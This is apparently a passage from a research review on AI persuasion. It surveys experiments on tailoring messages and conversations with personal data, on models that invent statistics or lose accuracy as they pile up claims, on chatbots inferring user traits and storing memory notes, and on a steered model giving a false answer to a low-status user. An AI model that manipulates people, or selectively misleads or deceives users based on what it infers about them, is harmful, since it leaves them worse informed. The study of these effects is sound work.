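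The researchers then asked two models to rephrase advertisements for people high or low in openness, and tested each set on about 800 people. The effect of mismatch was 0.01 with GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 0.03 with ChatGPT. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In a simulation of 100,000 people, they estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people. But the simulation counts someone as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the middle of the scale, and a person can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their mind. The experiments also didn't test a generic advertisement, so they can't show how much a campaign would gain from tailoring compared with sending everyone one good message.

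A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), added pop-up warnings to political advertisements tailored to personality. Across three studies, the warnings did not remove the advantage of the tailored versions. Similarly, the banners about sycophantic chatbots did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence.

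*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier studies in which messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit people's psychological profiles worked better than messages that did not fit. Most of those tests did not include a generic message for comparison. In one that did, people were willing to pay about $117 more for a weekend in Rome after seeing a tailored advertisement than after seeing a generic one, but the difference for a pair of sneakers was not statistically significant.

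In Meguellati and colleagues' first experiment, 400 people rated one-line phone advertisements. GPT-3.5 had written some of them for people high in openness or in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. On a five-point scale, people high in openness gave the openness advertisement 4.14, and other people gave it 3.71. The neuroticism advertisement scored slightly lower among the people it was written for (3.84) than among others (4.00), though this difference could be due to chance. The experiment compared different people reading the same message, so the openness result might only mean that open people are keener on new phones.

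Their second experiment did not tailor advertisements to personality. Newer models wrote advertisements based on general principles of persuasion, such as expert authority or popularity with other buyers, and an image generator supplied the pictures. Of 800 people who each saw one AI advertisement next to a human one, 59.1% preferred the AI version. The share was between 56% and 64% in every age group and did not differ significantly between men and women. The experiment used only one pair of advertisements for each principle, so the margin over human advertisers may not hold more widely. Still, it gives an example of untailored messages that appealed about equally to men and women and to people of different ages.

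### Demographics and politics

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran the largest early test with all the necessary comparisons. They collected ten attributes from each of 8,587 Americans, including age, occupation, religion, party and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words in real time, each arguing for one of four policy positions. Some people received a message tailored to between one and nine of their real attributes, some received one tailored to incorrect attributes, some received a generic message, and some received no message. The researchers instructed the model to use the attributes to choose its arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them.

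The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with no message.

| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

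On average, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The experiment is therefore consistent with a small benefit from tailoring under these conditions, but not with a large one.

The NATO results show why the choice of comparison matters. Correct tailoring beat wrong tailoring by 4.66 points. A researcher who compared only those two messages would have reported a strong effect of microtargeting, but the generic message beat both. On digital privacy, tailored messages appeared to do a little better than generic ones, but they did just as well when they were written for the wrong person. If the difference was more than chance, accurate knowledge of the reader didn't cause it.

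Tailoring to more attributes did not significantly change the effect either (0.13 points per additional attribute), and no single attribute was more useful than the others. The only difference between the groups the researchers compared was that people aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. People who received a correctly tailored message were, however, 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to say it would appeal to someone somewhat similar to them, and 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

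Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the null result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they repeat that they tested one model and one way of prompting it, and that their estimate might be a lower bound for what tailoring with AI can achieve. GPT-4 was the best public model when they ran the experiment in July 2023, and current models are far more capable.

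Later research has not settled whether personalized messages are more persuasive than generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalized its messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes mixed results. It reports that messages tailored to personality or values can outperform generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic data. It also notes that other large studies found little benefit from personalization over strong generic prompts.

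### One generic message against a conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring alongside another common idea, that people change their minds more when they have to engage with an argument. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the person's existing view, and it did so in one of four ways:

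- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, as reported at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counseling in which the model asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order, but the first three were about equally persuasive. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with a control group, and people's willingness to vote for a candidate with the opposing view rose by a similar amount. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so any advantage of tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

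In the motivational interview, the model offered no new information and only responded to what people brought up. Its weak effect suggests that much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves. Longer conversations might have had a larger effect, as these lasted a few minutes at most.

Argyle and colleagues also compared the four kinds of text by computer, and the full texts from each approach formed their own cluster. When they reduced each text to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the clusters largely overlapped. This suited their purposes because it meant that no approach had better arguments than the others. It also means that tailoring mostly changed how the model presented its case and hardly changed the case itself. The speaker in the statin example gave each listener different facts, so a null result for tailored presentation is weak evidence about what that speaker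 could gain.

### Tailoring to the wrong person

A system that infers people's traits will sometimes get them wrong, so the harm from a wrong guess matters as much as the benefit of a right one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured both with real money. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Half the posts came from GPT-4.5 and half from human writers. Some were generic, some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some fitted an opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

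In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain from correct tailoring was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent per post.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the AI. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human writers. In the first, the writers were students and researchers in the behavioral sciences, who wrote for many different groups. In the second, they were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writer and reader explains the better result. The statistics don't show that the gain was limited to human posts, but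 readers' ratings of the AI posts suggest it was. In the second experiment, readers rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55.

These numbers show how accurate a profile has to be before tailoring is worthwhile. Suppose a system has the right profile with probability p. Tailoring beats a generic message on average if

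p × T + (1 − p) × W > G, or equivalently p > (G − W) / (T − W)

as long as correct tailoring beats wrong tailoring. For donations in the second experiment, the threshold is only about 4%, because wrong tailoring cost almost nothing. For the ratings of AI posts it is just over 100%, so even a perfect profile would not have helped. The same is true of the average result in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. Real profiles are more likely to have one or two errors than to be wrong about everything, so a typical mistake probably costs less than these opposite profiles did.

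Caffier and colleagues told both the AI and the human writers to avoid false claims, so their experiments come closer than most to testing a truthful speaker. But they didn't measure what readers came to believe about the charities, and a donor can give more without being misled.

### A test with real advertisements

Survey participants read messages more carefully than people scrolling through Facebook. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, therefore ran real advertisements on Meta's platforms in the UK for a Guardian article. They used three models to write the text and targeted women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 and over. Each group had its own campaign with five versions of the advertisement: one with an image and no text, one with generic text, and three with tailored text. Of the tailored versions, one adapted the tone,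 one added themes that the article didn't contain, and one emphasized details from the article that might suit the group.

The third way is selective emphasis, as in the ski-resort example. Given an article about hiking, for instance, a model might stress physical challenge to men and scenery to women. The researchers checked the advertisements for factual accuracy before using them. Selective emphasis had no reliable advantage over the generic text. It drew a response, such as a like or a comment, from 25% of the women who saw it, compared with 21% for the generic text. The figures were 21% and 22% for men, 21% and 20% for young adults, and 19% for both versions among older adults. The other two kinds of tailoring brought no consistent improvement either, and adapting the tone was associated with significantly lower engagement among older adults.

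This was not a true randomized experiment, because Meta divided the audience among the versions but its algorithm then chose which people in each part saw the advertisement. Each version also reached only about 480 to 820 people, too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. And engagement is a poor measure of persuasion, since the image with no text did about as well as the versions with text.

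The researchers surveyed 200 people from each of the four groups to see how people judged the texts without the algorithm. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic version as the most appealing. Older adults preferred the version with added themes.

El Fraihi and colleagues found clearer effects on who saw the advertisements. They ran some of them without targeting, so Meta's algorithm chose the audience. With no text, 63% of the people reached were men. A text whose tone suited women reduced this to 54%. Texts that stressed details for young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%. Adapting the tone or adding themes for older adults, however, cut their share from 14% to 8%. Tailoring a message may therefore have more effect on whom the platform shows it to than on whether it persuades them.

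### Why the gains are small

One reason is that people often respond similarly to the same argument. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages had broadly similar effects across demographic groups. Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial opinions and found that some groups were easier to persuade than others, but tailored and generic messages generally did about equally well within each group.

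Demographic data are also a weak basis for a listener model. Two Democrats of the same age can hold different views on NATO for different reasons. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine language models in which none accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They suggest that training on human feedback may make this worse by pushing a model toward the most common view in each group. A message based on that view could seem stereotyped to group members who don't share it, which might explain why tailored messages sometimes did worse than generic ones.

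Finally, a generic message can outperform tailored ones. In the two-attribute example, a seller who showed everyone the attribute that 80% of buyers preferred had an acceptance rate of 42.6%. A seller who used each buyer's profile and picked the right attribute 70% of the time would have a rate of only 38.4%, because the profile is less reliable than the majority preference. A careful seller would depart from the generic message only when the evidence about a buyer was strong. A language model told to tailor every message may depart from it even when the profile contains nothing useful.

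These reasons apply mainly to the kind of information the experiments used. Someone's age and party reveal little about whether they fear muscle pain more than a heart attack, or which side effects they have already heard of. In MindGames, o3 did far better against the scripted target when it could see exactly which facts the target knew and what it valued. Argyle and colleagues also mention that background information that is harder to obtain might make a bigger difference than the traits they used. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), a study of replies to harmful posts online, gives this idea some support. The writer of a single message also can't learn from the reader's response, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected that personalization might help more in a conversation.

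## Experiments on conversations with personal data

A speaker in a conversation can choose each argument based on the reply to the last one, so personal data might help more there than in a single message. The results of the two best-known experiments seem to conflict. In one, GPT-4 was far more persuasive in debates when it had a little personal data about its opponent. In the other, which was many times larger, personal data added less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect.

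### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people recruited online take part in written debates. Each person first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then debated GPT-4 or another participant on a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer assigned sides at random, so many people argued for a view they didn't hold. Both debaters wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion in about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

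In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers, and GPT-4 had instructions to use them to choose more persuasive arguments. The researchers also sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them. The experiment had 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

| Opponent | Saw the survey answers | Odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
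|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No | Comparison group | |
| Person | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people who debate another person rate their opponent's position 4 or higher afterward. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of 44%. In this example, an 81% increase in the odds means 14 more people in every 100 reach that level of agreement.

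People in the comparison group debated another person who had no personal data about them, so the 81.2% combines the effects of replacing that person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of the data and gives 1.49, which means that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, which implies a confidence interval from about 2% to 117%. The result only just reached statistical significance and the true effect could be very small, although they write that GPT-4 with data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it.

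It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Its writing scored very similarly with and without the survey answers on measures such as readability and analytical style. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, people tended to move slightly toward the side they argued for. GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come partly from preventing this.

The human comparison group has also become less informative as models have improved. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between models and people (0.02 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and the only personalized study it included was this same debate experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people had text conversations with an AI or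 a human persuader without being told which. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AI models moved opinions about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Neither result shows how much personal data add to persuasion.

### Three ways to personalize

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, directly compared models with and without personal data on a much larger scale. They collected 76,977 responses from people in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. The model then argued for the position in a conversation of up to ten turns, which lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement again.

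The experiments confirmed that a conversation can persuade people more than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage in shorter conversations with GPT-4. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

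The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways.

1. *Prompting.* They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
2. *Fine-tuning.* They trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The data included the participant's rating and explanation and nine other items, such as age, ideology, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to them.
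3. *A reward model.* They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In the personalized version, the reward model could see the same data about the participant.

The table shows how many percentage points personal data added with each method. "Open models" are those the researchers trained for conversation themselves, and "developer-trained models" include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

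| Method | Models | Gain from personal data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Open | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| Prompting | Developer-trained | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| Prompting, second conversation | GPT-4o | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning | Open | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model | Open | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Reward model, second study | Developer-trained | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
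| Reward model, third study | Developer-trained | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning and reward model | Open | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Average of all comparisons | All | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The average also includes models from the second and third studies that had no extra training in persuasion. Conversations without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 points, so adding the data made them about 5% more persuasive. The effect is small, but the experiments were large enough to show that it is very unlikely to be zero.

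Other changes made a bigger difference. A reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51%. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. The difference was 2.29 points (confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75).

These comparisons need some care because the 51% is the largest gain from training, while the 0.43 points is an average across all the ways of personalizing. The average gain from a reward model was 2.32 points for open models (1.89 to 2.75) but 0.63 for developer-trained ones (0.21 to 1.05). For the models that most people use, adding a reward model was therefore not clearly more effective than adding personal data. A developer's own training can matter much more, as two versions of GPT-4o released seven months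 apart differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested instructions that depend heavily on understanding the listener. "Moral reframing" means connecting a position to the listener's own values, and "deep canvassing" means drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than the basic instruction, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Learning about the listener leaves less room in a conversation for arguments, and these models did not compensate by choosing better ones.

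### More facts, less accuracy

The instruction to use facts worked best, so Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasiveness (0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions overall, and 75% among developer-trained models.

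The number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive the models were. In the third study, telling models to use facts raised the number of claims per conversation from 4.3 with the basic instruction to 21.8, but added only 2.8 points of persuasion, or 0.16 per added claim. In the second study, an increase from 3.4 to 9.1 claims added 2.1 points, or 0.36 per added claim. Extra facts may therefore matter less when there are already many. Telling models to emphasize that other people agreed with the position nearly tripled the number of claims in the third study, to 12, but made the models 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic instruction did. Each instruction also changed much else about the conversation, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding a fact.

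The most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of two professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that a model asked for many facts soon runs out of relevant ones it can state reliably and adds less reliable ones.

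The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive (its estimated effect fell by 0.7 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to +0.3). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. Conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

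A speaker limited to true facts could still make many one-sided claims. In the most persuasive conversations, which combined the best models, instructions, training and data, opinion moved by 15.9 points. Models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Removing those would leave about 16 accurate claims, over three times as many as in the average conversation, all from a speaker arguing for one side. A speaker can mislead people with a large number of one-sided facts and no personal data, as the simulated fact-only bot with a fixed aim did. The experiments don't show how persuasive the accurate claims would have been alone.

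### Invented statistics and hidden sensors

Two much smaller experiments gave models other kinds of information. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate four versions of GPT-4o-mini and read two written arguments, one by a person and one by the model. In every debate, the model received the participant's initial opinion. The personalized version also received their age, gender, profession, education, country and scores on a personality test. Another version could invent statistics. The mixed version used three copies of the model. One suggested what would appeal to the participant, another found or invented statistics to match, and the last wrote the reply.

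| Version | Average shift toward the model, on a 7-point scale | Chance of any shift toward the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 43% |
| Personalized | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34% |
| Statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 44% |
| Mixed | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51% |

The order could be due to chance, because the margins of error are large. Still, the transcripts suggest how the same information might help or hinder. The personalized version devoted much of its replies to empathizing and restating the participant's opinion. The statistics version sometimes chose numbers that would not matter to its listener. For example, it told a supporter of climate regulation how much the rules would cost companies. The mixed version used the profile to help choose which statistic to present, which is much closer to how the speaker in the statin case used each listener's fears.

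But a model that can invent statistics can always produce one that suits the listener, while a truthful speaker might find that none exists. Also, only the mixed version had three copies of the model plan each reply, so its result can't be attributed to the profile alone.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much their heart rate and pupil size varied while they listened and replied. Participants didn't know this at first, and before they found out, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had these signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinion moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those with signals and 26% of those without, an odds ratio of 3.2.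 On average, opinion moved 0.57 points further with signals on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

The signals came with instructions to infer the person's emotional state and adapt the tone, which the model didn't otherwise have. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without them. People may have found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive. Giving the model another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would have tested this. If the model had been just as persuasive, knowledge of the listener's body would not explain the result.

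After the researchers told participants about the sensors, the advantage in ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear change in how far opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or practice could explain the drop.

### Chat history and memory

A chatbot that someone uses every day can have much more information about them than these models had. In the debates, GPT-4 received only six survey answers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored in its memory about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. Just over half contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it.

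Developers can design an AI system's memory to help it persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance sales system that keeps a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, a record of which strategies have worked and a history of concessions. The customers are personas, so the paper doesn't show how real buyers would respond.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a longer test with people who used an AI assistant for their own purposes. In some conversations, the assistant argued against the user's existing view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This had little effect on users' views. The experiment didn't compare an assistant that had detailed information about its users with one that didn't, so it can't separate the value of a listener model from the difficulty of changing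 political views during ordinary use. It does suggest that a large effect in a nine-minute survey conversation may not accumulate over weeks.

### Why the results differ

The two main experiments may agree more closely than their headline results appear to. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data moved opinion 0.36 points further than a person without data, on a scale from 1 to 5. In their main analysis, about two-thirds of GPT-4's advantage, measured in log odds, came from the data. If the data accounted for the same share of the 0.36 points, it added 0.24 points, or 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a rough interval from almost zero to 12. That interval includes the 0.43 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

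Small experiments are also likely to overestimate an effect when they detect one. In the largest of the comparisons with personal data, final opinions varied by about 16 points around what people's initial opinions predicted. With that much variation, an experiment needs around 43,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. With 300 conversations, the number GPT-4 had in the debate experiment, the difference would need to be about 5 points for the same chance of detection. An experiment of that size would usually miss a difference of 0.43 points, and would greatly overestimate it if it did detect it.

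The designs may also have produced different effects. Even without personal data, a chatbot adapts to what people say. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion by AI models, gives the example of a client who mentions being a "lab tech". The model infers a scientific outlook from this and reframes its argument accordingly. Comparing conversations with and without personal data therefore measures only what the data add to what the model can learn by talking.

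The two-attribute model from earlier shows how misleading that can be. A seller who has to guess which attribute a naive buyer prefers wins acceptance 30% of the time. If the buyer's questions let the seller identify the attribute 80% of the time, acceptance is 42.6%, and if a profile raises identification to 82%, acceptance rises to 43.4%. An experiment that added the profile would measure a gain of 0.8 percentage points, although the seller's whole listener model raised acceptance by more than 13 points.

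Participants in the debates with GPT-4 argued for sides they had not chosen, so they revealed less about their beliefs than people in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, who could say what they really thought. Someone defending school uniforms might dislike them. GPT-4 could not easily learn that person's beliefs from their arguments, so a survey answer such as their political affiliation may have been more useful.

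Message length may also matter. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose which argument to make. A model that can present 25 claims has less need to predict which one would work, because it can include them all. This matches the two-attribute model, in which a listener model is valuable because the seller can show only one attribute.

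More detailed data don't always lead to larger gains. The data in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments included people's own explanations of their views, which should be a better guide to what would persuade them than age or gender. The gain was still small, which the researchers take as evidence that people respond to arguments in broadly similar ways. That may be right for most political issues, but it is less likely to hold for a choice such as whether to take a statin. Unlike the profiles in MindGames, the written explanations also don't list which facts the listener already knows.

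All these models are also older than the ones people use today. Newer models may be better at deciding which parts of a profile matter, a skill that GPT-4o-mini seemed to lack in the personalized debates.

### Agreement and accuracy

The best estimate from these experiments is that knowing a listener helps a model win agreement slightly. The experiments are not enough to establish the claim about misleading true statements, because the models could also make false statements and researchers measured only agreement with a position or ratings of persuasiveness.

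Persuading someone can leave them better or worse informed. Suppose a person thinks immigration accounts for 60% of population growth, when the true figure is 40%, and a model presents accurate data to argue that the effect is smaller than people think. If their estimate falls to 45%, the model has persuaded and informed them, but if it falls to 15%, the model has persuaded and misled them. Asking whether they support an immigration policy could show the same change of opinion in both cases.

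Scoring the accuracy of the model's claims doesn't solve this problem, because the scores miss what the model leaves out. Most newer experiments on personalization also don't measure whether people's beliefs are accurate. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, people judge a flood-protection budget for an invented city while an assistant explains its answers with analogies from each person's background. The researchers chose opinions instead of factual claims so that the assistant's accuracy would not affect the results. This helps isolate the effect of presentation, but it leaves out the accuracy of people's beliefs, which is the outcome that matters here.

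### The missing experiment

A direct test of the claim would vary what the speaker knows about the listener, as MindGames did, and restrict the speaker to accurate statements, as Costello and colleagues' third experiment did. It would also measure how accurate the listener's beliefs become.

The test could use a decision about a medicine. The experimenters would write 20 facts about its benefits and risks and have doctors check them. The speaker could show only four of these facts, word for word, and add nothing else. This would prevent false statements more reliably than telling the speaker to be truthful. Because of the limit of four, the speaker would also have to decide what to leave out.

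Participants would first say what they feared, what they already knew and what they would need to hear before taking the medicine. The experimenters would then randomly assign each person to a speaker with one of four kinds of knowledge. Every speaker would use the same model and have the same aim of getting people to take the medicine or refuse it.

| What the speaker knows | What the condition would measure |
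|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | How far one well-chosen selection misleads people in general |
| Another participant's answers | The effect of telling the model to personalize |
| The listener's own answers | The effect of accurate knowledge of the listener |
| Replies to a few questions of its own | Whether the model can acquire useful knowledge unaided |

The speaker with no individual knowledge would have to choose its four facts before the listener said anything, so that it couldn't adapt. A weak generic message would make personalization look better than it is, so the experimenters should test many selections on other people first and use the most effective one. Giving one group another participant's answers would keep the length and style of the instructions the same. The experiment with the hidden sensors lacked this control. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) uses a similarly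 careful design, in which an AI argues for a ranking of companies, two kinds of personalization are either on or off, and every participant can consult the same company profiles.

Participants would estimate specific quantities, such as how many people in 100 would get muscle pain because of the medicine. They would do this before seeing the four facts, after seeing them, and again after seeing all 20. If b₀, b₁ and b* are the three estimates, the amount by which the speaker misled the person is

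E = |b₁ − b*| − |b₀ − b*|

A positive E means that the selection moved the person away from their own full-information benchmark. Suppose the woman in the statin case first guesses 10 in 100, guesses 27 after hearing the one-sided figure, and settles on 1 after hearing everything. Her E is 26 − 9 = 17. Someone who starts at 30, moves to 5 and ends at 1 has an E of 4 − 29 = −25. This E is negative because the selection brought them closer to the benchmark, even if the speaker chose it for its own purposes.

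Seeing the facts in two stages might affect the final answer, since people can cling to what they heard first. To check for this, a separate group would see all 20 facts at once. The last stage would also correct any false beliefs the experiment had created. Participants would need to make a choice as well as give estimates, because two people with the same accurate estimates can reasonably decide differently.

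The main comparison would be the average E with the listener's own answers minus the average E with another participant's answers. If this difference were positive, and E were also higher with the listener's own answers than with the best generic selection, a listener model would have made a truthful speaker more misleading. If all the speakers misled people about equally, selecting facts would be harmful, but knowing about the individual would not add to the harm.

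The experimenters could also add conditions in which they give the model the same knowledge and tell it to inform people as well as it can in four facts. They could then test whether a listener model helps an honest speaker move people toward the benchmark as much as it helps a partisan speaker move them away from it. They could also repeat the test using participants' real chat histories, with their consent, instead of the survey answers.

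How many participants the experiment needs would depend on how much listeners differ. If the gain were as small as the average for political arguments, it would need tens of thousands. A pilot could find a subject on which people differ sharply in what they fear and know, where a listener model is most likely to make a difference. Finding no effect on that subject would be strong evidence against the claim. Any effect found would still need to be tested on subjects where people are more alike.

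## What models infer about users and whether they change the facts they give

In the experiment outlined above, researchers would give the speaker a profile of each listener. A chatbot in everyday use has to build its own listener model from what people write, and it may not use that model to choose which facts to give them. There is now good evidence that models can infer a lot about their users. Evidence that they then leave out different facts for different users has grown quickly in 2026, but few of the studies measure what people end up believing.

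### What a chatbot can learn without asking

o3 seldom asked its human targets anything, but people reveal a lot unprompted. Language models can work out someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adds that such inferences can accumulate over repeated conversations.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks. Each student sent 90 queries on average. Two models then read each student's conversations and described the student's politics and personality. GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics was at least somewhat accurate according to 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's was according to 45%. The models were better at describing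 personality, probably because everyday queries reveal more about it.

Memory keeps this knowledge between conversations. Zannettou found that ChatGPT writes nearly all of its stored notes about users without being asked. Jain and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini can use a user's entire search history and the Meta AI app uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram.

When models write memory notes about a user, they can record a passing remark as a permanent trait. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) simulated users who mentioned, while organizing a garage or planning a dinner, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote memory notes about the conversation. Three recorded the remark every time, and the other two did so in 99% and 78% of cases. In one note, GPT-6 Luna recommended gentle, reassuring language for the user and did not mention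 the garage.

### Looking for a user model inside the system

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a listener model inside Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. As this model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as lists of 5,120 numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

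p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a list of numbers from inside the model, θ is the list of weights, and σ turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues trained probes on thousands of conversations in which a language model played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes identified the right category 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

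The researchers then shifted the numbers in the direction associated with a particular kind of user. For each trait, they asked 30 questions under opposite settings, such as high and low status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model being studied initially suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. This was false, whereas a misleading true answer would have described only the connecting flights.

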